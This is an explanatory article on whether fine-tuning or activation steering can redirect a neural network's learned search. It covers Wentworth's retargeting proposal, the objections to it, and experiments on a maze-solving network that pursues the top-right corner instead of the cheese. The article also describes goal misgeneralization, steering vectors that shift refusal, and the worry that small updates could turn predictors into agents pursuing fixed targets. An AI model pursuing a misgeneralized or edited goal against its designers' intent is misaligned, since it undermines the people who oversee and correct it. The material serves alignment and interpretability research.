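# Can a neural network's learned search be pointed at a new goal by fine-tuning or activation steering?

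## What search, goals and small interventions mean inside a neural network

Retargeting a trained neural network means changing its target while leaving intact its ability to reach targets. A target is a state or object that the network's behaviour aims at, such as a particular square in a maze. The idea depends on a guess that training leaves some networks with a learned search, a process that considers possible actions or plans and selects among them by how well they reach a target. If the search takes its target as an input, much as a route planner takes a destination, then a small change inside the network might redirect the same search to a different target. AI safety researcher John Wentworth bases a proposal for aligning AI systems on this possibility in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Others worry that an equally small change might turn a network that only makes predictions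 into one that pursues goals of its own.

### Weights, activations and ways to change them

A neural network computes its output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. For example, a unit with two inputs and weights of 0.5 and −0.25 has an activation of 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 when its inputs are 3 and 2, and an activation of 2 when they are 5 and 2. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour can overwrite an activation, which affects only the current run, or change a weight, which affects every run from then on.

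A policy network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one with 3.5 million weights. Its input is a 64 × 64 colour picture of a maze, and its five possible actions are up, down, left, right and do nothing. Another group had trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by trial and error so that actions leading to reward become more probable. The network earned a reward of 10 whenever it reached a piece of cheese, and training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 generated mazes.

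Predictive models learn from data. Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model should put a high probability on "Paris". Given the first twenty moves of a chess game, a model trained on game records should put a high probability on whatever the player did next. The training penalises wrong predictions, regardless of who wins the game.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, which changes its weights. For example, giving the maze network more training with the reward in the bottom-left corner might shift nearly all of its 3.5 million weights by small amounts.

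Activation steering leaves the weights alone and edits activations as the network runs. The edit can be as simple as overwriting one number. More often it adds a whole list of numbers, a steering vector, to one layer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the usual form for language models:

h̃ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's list of activations, v is the steering vector, α sets how strongly v is applied, and h̃ is the list that the rest of the network receives. Researchers often compute v with the method used in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, record a layer's activations at the last word or word fragment of each text, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which average (2, 0, 1) on requests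 the model refuses and (1, 0, 3) on requests it answers. The difference is (1, 0, −2). Adding half of it to the activations (1, 1, 2) gives (1.5, 1, 1) and should make a refusal somewhat more likely. Researchers have steered refusal, personality and factual accuracy with similar methods, though it remains unclear precisely why they work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, without changing them, to test whether the activations carry some piece of information. For a maze network, researchers might record a layer's activations in several thousand mazes and train the probe to predict which square holds the cheese. If the probe succeeds on new mazes, the layer carries the cheese's position. To find out whether later layers use that position, researchers have to edit the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

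### A search program and a stored table

A program can search without trying out complete plans one after another. For example, a simple program can find its way to any square on an empty 5 by 5 grid. It writes 0 on the target, 1 on the target's neighbours, 2 on their unmarked neighbours, and so on until every square has a number. Then it keeps stepping to a neighbour with a lower number. If it starts at the bottom left and the target is at the top right, the starting square gets an 8, and the squares above it and to its right both get a 7, so either step will do. If the target is at the bottom right instead, the starting square gets a 4, the square to its right gets a 3 and the square above it gets a 5, so the program goes right. There are 70 shortest routes from the bottom left to the top right, and the program finds one without listing any of them.

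Redirecting this program only requires naming one of 25 squares. That takes about 4.6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

A stored table could replace the search by listing the best move from each square to (5,5). Of its 25 entries, 24 are up or right, and the entry for (5,5) is stay. Changing the target to (1,1) means rewriting all 25, because the best move from every other square is now left or down. With five possible moves per entry, the full table takes about 58 bits to write out. A nearer target can require fewer changes. If the table's rule is to go up first and then right, moving the target from (5,5) to its left-hand neighbour (4,5) changes only two entries. The size of the change needed to redirect the table therefore depends on how much the old and new routes have in common, while for the search it is the same for every target.

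Easy redirection does not prove that a system searches. A bigger table could hold the best moves for all 25 targets, 625 entries in total, and a user could redirect it by naming a square, just as with the search program. The two behave differently when the layout changes in a way the table does not cover. If someone adds a wall and gives the search program the new map, it renumbers the squares and finds a way around, while the table's stored moves still lead into the wall. An experimenter who has redirected a network on familiar layouts therefore still has to test it on unfamiliar ones before concluding that it searches.

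On larger problems, a search also needs heuristics, which are quick estimates or rules that let it skip most possibilities. On the grid, one heuristic is the number of columns and rows between a square and the target. It ignores walls, but it helps the search choose which squares to try first, and it works for any target. Another heuristic, "prefer squares that are higher up and further right", only works for targets near the top-right corner. If the target were somewhere else, a program that relied on this heuristic would need a new rule as well as a new target.

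No number inside a trained network is labelled "target". The network might compute the target from each input and hold it in the activations, where steering could change it. The target might instead be stored in the weights and be the same for every input, the way a programmer can write a destination into the code instead of asking the user for one. Fine-tuning would then be the more natural tool, though steering might still override the result later in the computation.

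### Perception, target and habit

An edit that makes a network go somewhere new may have worked in one of several different ways. Suppose a program starts at (1,1) on a grid with a coin at (2,4) and a key at (5,5). It records where each object is and searches for a route to the coin. It also has a habit of moving up or right regardless of what the grid contains, and this habit takes over on one step in ten.

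Three different edits would send the program to the top-right corner. Overwriting the coin's recorded position with (5,5) would change the program's perception. Its target would still be the coin, but it would find no coin there. Changing the target from "coin" to "key" would send it to the same corner because the key is there. Strengthening the habit until it determines every step would make the program drift up and right into the corner without using a target.

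An observer who saw only this grid could not tell which edit was made. Moving the key to (1,5) reveals a changed target, because only the program with that edit follows the key. To distinguish the false record from the strengthened habit, the observer can add a dead end whose only exit is on the left. A program searching for a route to (5,5) backs out and goes around, while a program acting on habit pushes against the wall.

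Psychologists make a similar distinction for people and animals. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, outcomes regulate goal-directed actions, while preceding stimuli trigger habits as reflexes. Networks do not always fit clearly into one category. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting one steering vector from the maze network mostly had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the vector may affect perception. They suggest that a different vector raises the "priority" of going to the top-right corner, which could mean that the corner has more influence as a target or that the habit of going there is stronger.

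The difference matters even when the edited network ends up where the experimenter wanted it. Falsifying the coin's position can send the grid program to any of the 25 squares, but the program still seeks only coins. No false position will make it fetch the key first and then return to the start, or keep away from coins altogether.

### What makes an intervention small

Reports of "small" edits are hard to compare unless we know what was small about them. The obvious measure is the number of activations or weights the edit changes. A layer halfway through the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern across the image. The layer therefore holds 32,768 activations, and changing one of them was enough to redirect the network part of the time. A steering vector for the same layer can change all 32,768, and fine-tuning can change all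 3.5 million of the network's weights.

By that count the steering vector looks like a large intervention, yet computing it takes only two runs of the network and a subtraction. So the comparison should also include the amount of extra training, measured as the examples or steps needed for the new behaviour relative to those needed for the original. For the maze network, two million further steps would be one per cent of its first training, while steering takes none. Steering vectors usually need less data than conventional fine-tuning, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), and they take little compute to apply while the model runs. Neither count includes the researchers' labour. Changing one activation in 32,768 is a tiny edit, but finding the right activation can take far longer than changing it.

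Another measure of an intervention is whether someone must find a new edit for each situation. Naming the square (5,5) redirects the grid program from any starting point on any map. Mini and colleagues found that the vector that hides the cheese from the maze network worked in another maze only if the cheese lay within about two tiles of its original position. In language models, a steering vector may work on some inputs and fail, weaken or even reverse on others, according to the review of earlier work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). If an operator must compute a new edit for every input, the operator is making part of the choice each time, which weakens the case that the network has a new target.

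### Prediction and the pursuit of outcomes

A predictive model might also contain a search. Suppose a model learns to predict the next step in records of walks on the empty 5 by 5 grid, where each walker takes a shortest route to some square of its own. After a walker starts at (1,1) and goes up twice, 15 squares are possible destinations. If the walker then turns right, 12 remain. If the model works out routes to the remaining squares and spreads its probabilities over the steps on those routes, it is running a predictive search, meaning a search that a predictive model runs because it helps the model predict. The search takes its target from the record, so the target will probably change with the next walker. If the data included walkers who dawdle and double back, the best prediction for such a walker would often be a bad move for reaching the target.

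Outcome pursuit means choosing outputs because of the results they bring about, with a target that stays fixed when the context changes. If a robot carried out each step the model predicted, a model that pursued (5,5) would output "up" or "right" to bring the robot there, even when the record clearly showed the walker heading for the bottom-left corner. Its predictions would be less accurate as a result. When the walker is heading for (5,5), this model and one that only predicts the walker's steps could give identical outputs, so one has to change the context to see whether the target changes with it.

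The question is whether fine-tuning or activation steering can give a network's learned search a new target while leaving its skill at reaching targets intact, and how small the change can be. Using such a change to aim AI systems safely would require an edit that people can find on purpose, that changes the target rather than the network's perception or a habit, and that still works in untested situations. Less is needed to justify the worry that harmless predictors could become agents. It would be enough if a small update could give a predictive search a fixed target and tie the model's outputs to reaching it, and if ordinary further training could produce that update without anyone looking for it.

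## The argument that a learned search can be pointed at a new target

John Wentworth published *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* in August 2022 because he had noticed alignment researchers describing an elaborate scheme for training a safe AI system, remarking that it would work better with good interpretability tools, and then going back to the scheme. Interpretability tools show what the numbers inside a network represent and compute. Wentworth asked what researchers could do with very good interpretability tools and nothing else. He proposed finding the network's learned search and giving it a target that people have chosen, a plan he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

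### The proposal

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, according to Wentworth, is that the network forms an internal concept that would make a suitable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people). This would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners arrive at similar concepts because certain summaries of the world are useful to almost any of them. The second is that training leaves the network with a general-purpose search, which accepts many different targets.

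If both assumptions hold, researchers could find the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's target, either by rewiring the network or by overwriting the numbers that the search takes as input. Suppose an AI assistant plans its answers to get high ratings from users, and has learned a concept of what each user intends because this helps it predict ratings. Researchers would disconnect the search from ratings and connect it to the user's intentions. The assistant would still know everything it knew and plan just as well, but its plans would aim at what the user intends.

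Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing a target whose pursuit would actually be good, from inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained network has the target its designers chose. For example, a network rewarded for reaching a coin might learn to aim for the right-hand end of each level if the coin is always there in training. Wentworth argues that retargeting would solve inner alignment because people would set the network's target directly instead of hoping that training produces the right one. Retargeting does nothing for outer alignment, but he still counts it as progress because he thinks most other schemes only move the hard part of the problem elsewhere.

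He also lists difficulties with the plan. Researchers may have to translate the target into the network's own concepts, because no single concept matches it. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". Researchers may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that the network does not become capable while it still has the wrong target. He would not trust the plan with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

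If either assumption fails, he expects many rival schemes to have problems too. A network without a retargetable search might also be less dangerous. That is reassuring only if dangerous capability requires such a search, which he suggests may be true but does not argue for.

### Why a general search takes its target as an input

Much of the early scepticism came from readers who pictured search as proposing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. Five days later, Wentworth offered a different picture in *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defining a general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on that goal. The definition does not specify how the process finds the plan.

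Someone planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, usually narrows her options step by step rather than comparing complete trips. If she has little free time, she first looks for a gap in her calendar and then picks a store near where she will be. If she remembers that she needs frozen food, she looks for a gap just before she goes home. Each step rules out many trips without her having to consider them individually.

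People can direct their planning at very different goals. Wentworth's example is a colleague whose tasks over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad before Christmas. He did most of these only once, so he can't have learned a separate planning method for each.

Wentworth expects the target to be adjustable mainly because search works well when it calls itself on smaller problems. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route planner works out routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento, and each of these smaller searches has its own destination. A planner with Seattle hard-coded as its destination could not do them. So a search that calls itself has to accept different targets, even if its user only ever wants to go to Seattle.

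A search that calls itself on subproblems must accept more than one goal, so training on a single goal could leave a network with a search that people can redirect. That search might still not accept every goal. A planner trained only on routes to Sacramento must handle other cities if it calls itself to plan parts of the route, but it may have no way to represent "moderate this debate" as a destination. How far researchers could redirect a learned search would therefore depend on the variety of subproblems it solves.

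A general search also needs heuristics, and Wentworth has to explain how it could have them without learning a new set for every goal. One method is to relax the problem by ignoring most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide to the full problem. The shopper does this when she looks only at her calendar and sets aside stores and frozen food for the moment. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest route a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit can guide which squares to try first, wherever the exit is.

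He adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. A person with little free time should choose a time first, whether she is planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema, because her calendar limits all of them. The constraints set by physical laws, money and opening hours also stay the same across many goals. A search can also save effort by storing solutions to recurring subproblems. For example, someone who travels a lot can reuse the route from home to the airport for almost any trip.

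### Whether training would produce a general search

Wentworth takes his argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that training favours compact solutions, and that a search with a simple goal is often a compact way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a program that works out good chess moves can be much shorter than a book that lists them.

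Wentworth argues that training would favour compact solutions because more settings of the network contain them. If a solution depends on few weights, the others can take almost any value without breaking it. In a network with only ten weights, each either on or off, a solution that fixes four weights leaves six free and so works in 64 settings, while one that fixes eight works in only 4. A setting picked at random would therefore be 16 times more likely to contain the compact solution. Training does not pick at random, but Wentworth expects it to have a similar bias. If the network also faces many different problems, one general method should take up fewer weights than a separate method for each.

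In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) mainly objects that this argument counts the length of a program and ignores the computation needed to run it. Human programmers like short programs because their time is expensive. Training adjusts a network that has a fixed budget, which in Vendrov's illustration is 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better direct rule for choosing actions. He thinks the result might well be a loose bundle of heuristics.

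Vendrov allows for exceptions where there are few shortcuts to learn, such as randomly generated mazes. The maze network from the previous section trained on generated mazes, so finding search in it would be weak evidence that networks also learn to search on tasks where memorised patterns help a lot.

Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a person who considers a few dozen options is barely searching. Wentworth cares about how many different goals the process can handle. His definition is the useful one for retargeting, because an efficient planner that considers only three options but can plan for any goal would be easy to redirect. Vendrov's point about the budget still applies to such a planner, since working out a plan at run time takes computation however clever the method. After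 reading Wentworth's follow-up, Vendrov said he now thought algorithms like A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, were substantially more likely to appear inside networks. He thought the argument from subproblems only worked for networks that run the same weights repeatedly.

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) discusses how a learned search would be constrained by the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another, and it does not reuse its weights within a single run. If a search needs to score positions at five different stages, the transformer has to learn the scoring five times, in five different places. This removes much of the saving that made search look compact. It would probably make retargeting harder too, because an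 edit to one copy might leave the other four scoring for the old target. NicholasKees and janus consider it possible that transformers contain nothing we would call search.

The objection about steps is weaker now because, since 2024, developers have trained language models to write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Whatever the model writes becomes input for its next run, so the same weights may run thousands of times on one problem. A model could carry out a long search this way, even if no single run contains one. But the target of that search would then be at least partly in the text, where a user can change it by typing a different request. This leaves open whether a transformer also holds an adjustable target in its activations during a single run.

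Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a more general objection in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He regards retargetable search as a very specific claim about how intelligence works. Since researchers know little about how intelligence works, he starts by giving the claim a low probability, and he does not find the arguments strong enough to raise it much. He prefers safety methods that still help when interpretability tools are weak. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one might point out that its opponent has activations associated with making pathogens. That would be useful even if nobody could find a complete search process inside the network.

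Another commenter pointed out that the plan could also work without a learned search if programmers wrote the search themselves. Some AI systems learn a model of the world and use a hand-written planner to choose actions. Researchers could look for concepts in the learned model and set how much value the planner assigns to each. They would still need to find the right concept and know that it stays accurate in new situations.

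### Heuristics that serve only one target

Even if a network does search, Shah doubts that changing the target would be enough. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and choose the best. Most of its skill then lies in proposing good plans.

We can estimate this roughly in bits, as in the grid example. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. If a network picks the best of a million proposals, the part that made the proposals has already narrowed the options by about 312 bits. Suppose someone changes the target from "find a good restaurant" to "get the car repaired", and the network still proposes a million ways to get dinner. It will choose the one that comes closest to getting the car repaired, but probably none of them will come very close.

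Shah made the same point about A\*. He said that redirecting it would require changing both the goal and the heuristic, and that it is unclear how to change the heuristic. Wentworth replied that relaxing the problem generates heuristics automatically and that straight-line distance works for any two points in a maze. A small maze shows that each of them is right about some heuristics.

Three corridors meet at the start of this maze. The east exit is seven squares to the right of the start, and one corridor runs six squares towards it before ending at a wall. Another reaches that exit in 11 steps, going two squares up, seven right and two down. The third runs eight squares down to a south exit. The maze has 25 squares besides the start.

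A\* keeps a score for each square it could visit next:

score = steps taken from the start + estimated steps to the target

A\* always visits the square with the lowest score. With straight-line distance as the estimate, the first square of the dead end scores 1 + 6 = 7 and the first square of the open route scores 1 + 7.1 = 8.1, so A\* explores the dead end first. It visits 20 squares before reaching the east exit, including all six in the dead end and three in the corridor that leads south.

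Suppose instead that the program has a stored table of the true number of steps from every square to the east exit. The first square of the dead end now scores 1 + 12 = 13, because the shortest way out from there is one step back to the start and then the 11 steps of the open route. The first square of the open route scores 1 + 10 = 11, so A\* follows that route and visits only its 11 squares.

If the target changes to the south exit, the program that uses straight-line distance needs only the new exit's coordinates, and it visits 8 squares. The program that keeps the old table still prioritizes squares close to the east exit, so it reaches the south exit only after visiting all 24 other squares. To make it fast again, someone would have to replace all 26 entries in the table, one for each square including the start.

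The table helps a network that only ever has to reach the east exit, because it cuts the number of visits from 20 to 11. If the exit moved around during training, one table would help in some mazes and hurt in others, and a heuristic that takes the exit as an input would do better. How easily people can redirect a learned search may therefore depend a lot on how varied its targets were in training. Even a search trained on many exits might rely on heuristics that fail for another type of goal, such as visiting every corner.

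AI alignment researcher Mark Xu gave a larger example in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search, which one could point at another target, with heuristics that speed up the search by estimating which positions tend to lead to a win. It can also use tables of solved endgames, the positions that arise when few pieces remain. Xu asks what would happen if someone retargeted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this target is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, but a target such as finishing the game with as many pawns as possible illustrates his point. The old heuristics would rate a move that gives up three pawns to force checkmate as excellent, though it would be terrible for the new target. The endgame tables would be useless, and someone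 would have to compute new ones.

Xu thinks finding equally good heuristics for the new target would probably take an entirely separate learning process. For a goal like human values, an AI system that has the concept would still need to learn which actions serve those values in the long run. He also expects heuristics to multiply the speed of a search rather than add a little to it, so general methods would fall far behind specialised ones. He compares quicksort, a standard sorting method, with shuffling a list at random until it is in order. For ten items, random shuffling takes about 3.6 million attempts on average, while quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

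Quicksort also supports Wentworth's side, however. It accepts any consistent rule for ordering items, so it can sort names alphabetically or prices from high to low with no loss of speed. It is fast because in every ordering, if A comes before B and B comes before C, then A comes before C. Quicksort is therefore specialised for sorting but not for one target. Stockfish's knowledge of winning positions has a much narrower use. The question for a trained network is how much of its skill resembles quicksort and how much resembles the endgame tables.

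Commenters replying to Xu mostly accepted that specialised systems will be faster at their own tasks. One argued that such systems would not be generally intelligent, and that most of the extinction risk comes from systems that are. Another argued that a network able to handle many unfamiliar tasks must already have methods that carry over to new targets. After retargeting, it might pursue human values less efficiently than its old target, but still well enough.

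Xu was not convinced. He said that people are general too, but are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. He expected a gap like the one between modern neural networks and the support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, and thought such a gap would matter even if competition between AI systems were only moderate. His critic expected less competition and thought that people could retarget all the important systems. So part of the disagreement is about the world in which the edited network would operate, and experiments on the network could not settle that part.

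Developers could try to restore the lost skill by training the network further on its new target. But this extra training counts as part of the intervention, which weakens the claim that the change is small. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) lists the need to relearn heuristics among the main difficulties with Wentworth's plan. It suggests building retargeting into every step of training, for example through the reward, so that the network's skills develop around the intended target. This might well work better, but it loses the plan's appeal, which was that developers could redirect a finished network with one edit.

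### Which target to change

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Shah and Wentworth realized they had been imagining different networks. Shah had pictured one that only runs a single search. It turns each input into a description of the current situation, plans towards one fixed goal and carries out the first action of the plan. He saw no reason why training would give such a network general heuristics, because it only ever has one goal.

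Wentworth imagined a network with a search component. Other parts of the network form subgoals and pass them to the search, which returns plans. Shah agreed that this was possible but asked what retargeting would mean in that case. If someone permanently set the component's target to "what the user intends", the network could no longer use it for anything else.

Wentworth answers that only the outermost call, or use, of the search needs a new target. On a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, the outermost call is the request to get to Seattle, and the search for a route to Sacramento is a call inside it. If researchers change only the outermost call's target from Seattle to Denver, the search will choose new places on the way and can still aim for each of them in turn. Shah accepted that a network could be built like this and saw no strong reason why retargeting should fail on it, though he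 wondered where it would keep its concepts. He still expects real systems to depend heavily on skills tuned to their training, with search playing a minor part.

It may be hard to tell the outermost call from the others inside a real network. If the same component handles every call, a target of "Seattle" and a target of "Sacramento" may look much alike in the activations. An experimenter might change a subgoal and think she had changed the final target. Observing the network for longer should reveal the mistake, because it would go to the new place and then continue towards its original destination.

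Shah also asked whether we could retarget an adult human, given full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it, and said he expected not. Wentworth expected that we could, but that the result would be very different from a normal person. He argued that most people act mainly on stored solutions and habits and seldom use their general search, but would pursue a single target single-mindedly if it were fixed permanently. If he is right, successfully changing a system's goal might also turn it from one that mostly follows habits into one that plans all the time.

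### Whether researchers could find the search and the concept

Wentworth's plan requires locating two things, and nobody knows what either would look like in a large network. In hand-written programs, the target has a known form. A\* in a maze uses a pair of coordinates, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game, uses a function that scores positions. NicholasKees and janus point out that we do not know which form a target would take in a learned search. If it resembles coordinates, overwriting a few activations might be enough to change it. A scoring function spread over many weights would be much harder to replace.

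The concept could be a poor target even after researchers have found it. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a network learns its concepts only as precisely as its training requires. The paper compares this to an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because he wants to know whether it is wrong to eat them. His question depends on a concept that does not match what he cares about, so neither yes nor no is quite the right answer. Similarly, a network's concept of "what the user intends" might work well for ordinary requests, but as the network learns more, it could come to distinguish what users ask for from what they would want after reflection. The original edit does not determine which of these the search should then follow.

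Linear probes cannot settle whether a network searches. NicholasKees and janus give the example of researchers who found that probes trained on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could predict concepts such as king safety. The probes might instead have detected something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces on the board. A failed probe does not prove much either, since the network may store the information in a form the probe cannot read. Editing activations has a different problem, because related concepts are often so tangled that changing one disturbs the others.

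Hudson (2024) drafted most of *Searching for Searching for Search* in 2022, when he was excited about looking for individual steps of a search inside networks. By the time he published it, he thought that looking for search raised so many conceptual problems that it might not be worth pursuing.

One commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that finding a search could be useful even if nobody could redirect it. If researchers could read a network's target early in training and saw that it was wrong, they could restart with a modified training process and check the target again. This would take another training run, but they would not have to replace the heuristics of a finished network.

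## A maze-solving network redirected by changing one activation

Wentworth's plan needs a target that people can find inside a network and overwrite. In 2023 Mini and colleagues reported something close to such a target in the maze network from the first section. They changed a single number halfway through the network, and the mouse it controls often walked to a place they had chosen.

### A network that learned to go to the corner

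Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A network in an unfamiliar situation may stop doing anything sensible, or it may keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. They first demonstrated this in a game like the coin example in the previous section. When they moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the problem much rarer.

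Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a network's behaviour. The network might be acting like an agent that pursues some reward, or like a device that follows a rule without optimising anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the network earns little of the intended reward but its behaviour is more probable under the agent explanation.

Suppose a mouse walks ten steps straight to a square with no cheese on it. A device that picks evenly among the five actions would take exactly that route with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. An agent that heads for that square and takes the right step 90 per cent of the time would take it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. We don't know in advance which square the agent is heading for, but if there are 625 squares and each is equally likely to be the target, the route still has a probability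 of at least 0.35 ÷ 625, or about 0.0006. That is more than 5,000 times the probability under the random device. A device with a built-in habit of going up and right would give the route a much higher probability than the random one, so the comparison depends on which devices we allow. Langosco and colleagues computed such probabilities only for a simple grid world, and in the mazes they relied on where the mouse went.

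The maze experiment borrowed an idea from Hubinger. The cheese stayed in the top-right corner throughout training, and the mouse was then tested with the cheese elsewhere. It ignored the cheese and went to the corner. In a further test, the cheese appeared at random within a square region at the top right during training. As this region grew, the mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

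Mini and colleagues mainly studied the 5 by 5 network, one of 15 trained with regions from 1 by 1 up to 15 by 15. During its training, a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed the cheese, so the network had to use the cheese's position as well. The networks trained on 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right area. This fits the suggestion in the previous section that a network is easier to redirect if its targets varied during training, because an experimenter can redirect a network by changing the cheese's position in its activations only if the network responds to that position.

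Other groups have since repeated or rebuilt these experiments. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a mouse trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It got the same result in small mazes without dead ends. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the corner maze with new code and a simpler layout to test ways to prevent the failure.

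### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and walls fill the picture around the smaller ones. No maze has loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The network has no memory, so at every step it computes the action probabilities from the current picture of the whole maze.

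When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner and occasionally did neither. Mini and colleagues describe a maze where the mouse stood three squares from the cheese and still left for the corner. In another maze, it stopped well short of the corner. The network had learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training maze, so too little training does not explain this behavior.

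To find out whether the layout predicts the mouse's choice, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They kept only mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, because the mouse has no choice to make when the cheese lies on the way to the corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in its usual 5 by 5 region, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

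They then used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They fitted it on 80 per cent of the mazes, tested it on the other 20 per cent, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Three features were enough to predict the mouse's choice correctly 82.4 per cent of the time:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
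- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The regression makes a little over a third fewer errors than the constant prediction, so the layout clearly influences the outcome but leaves much of it unexplained.

The cheese's distance from the corner matters most. Leaving it out lowers accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others lowers it by less than one percentage point. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes. In one, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off its route but further from the corner, and the mouse walks past it.

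The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is more surprising, because walls make it a poor guide to the length of a route, and an agent trying only to reach its reward quickly would go by the number of steps. The regression suggests that when the cheese is the same number of steps away, the mouse is more likely to go for it if it is closer in a straight line. The team had predicted this from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals that different situations activate.

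The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two. Steps and straight-line distance are strongly correlated (0.886), which makes their influences hard to separate. The fitted weight for straight-line distance is negative (−0.516) when the regression uses only these three features, but positive (0.523) when it also includes three other distances. Mini and colleagues report that the sign did not flip when they repeated the larger regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and that their conclusions held on a second set of 10,000 mazes. But when a reader asked about correlated features, the team replied that straight-line distance had failed to predict the choice in some regressions on a second data set. It also had no weight in three of the other networks, those trained on 3 by 3, 11 by 11 and 12 by 12 regions, and a slightly positive one in the 14 by 14 network. So the effect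 may be real in the 5 by 5 network but not a usual result of this kind of training.

One commenter on the team's write-up concluded from these results that the network had learned several goals, each stronger in some situations than in others. People often describe misgeneralization as a network learning one wrong goal that training could not distinguish from the right one. "Go to the top-right region" does not fit that description, because it would have lost reward in training whenever the cheese was on another square of the region. Having several goals makes the network harder to redirect, because an edit that moves one target does not remove the network's tendency to go to the corner.

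### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The network has 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer passes the same small filter over every part of an image, so each channel it produces is a rough map of the maze. If a filter responds to cheese and the cheese moves left, the response on the map moves left too.

Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through channels halfway through the network that changed when the cheese was absent. He noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese slightly but reliably, and did not seem to affect anything else. Mini and colleagues then looked at how the activation maps changed as they moved the cheese, and found that 11 of the layer's 128 channels recorded its position. A search by eye could easily miss channels that record the position less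 obviously.

Information about the cheese may only become easy to see partway through the network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined earlier layers of one of the maze networks that Langosco's group trained. They found channels that responded to walls, paths and the mouse, but none that responded only to the cheese.

A channel that follows the cheese might also carry information about walls, or the later layers might not use it. Mini and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between mazes with different walls. They ran the network on maze B and recorded the 11 channels, which hold 2,816 activations in all. Then they ran it on maze A and overwrote the same channels with the recorded values. If these channels affect behaviour only by carrying the cheese's position, the mouse in maze A should behave as it did before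 the swap when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese in B is somewhere else, the mouse in A should behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

They made this swap in 200 mazes and checked the most probable action at the decision square. The action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The changes with matching positions mean that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, or that the swap disturbs the network in some other way. The swap may have worked even when the action stayed the same, because a new cheese position can lie in the same direction as the old one, and the mouse often ignores cheese far from the corner even without a swap.

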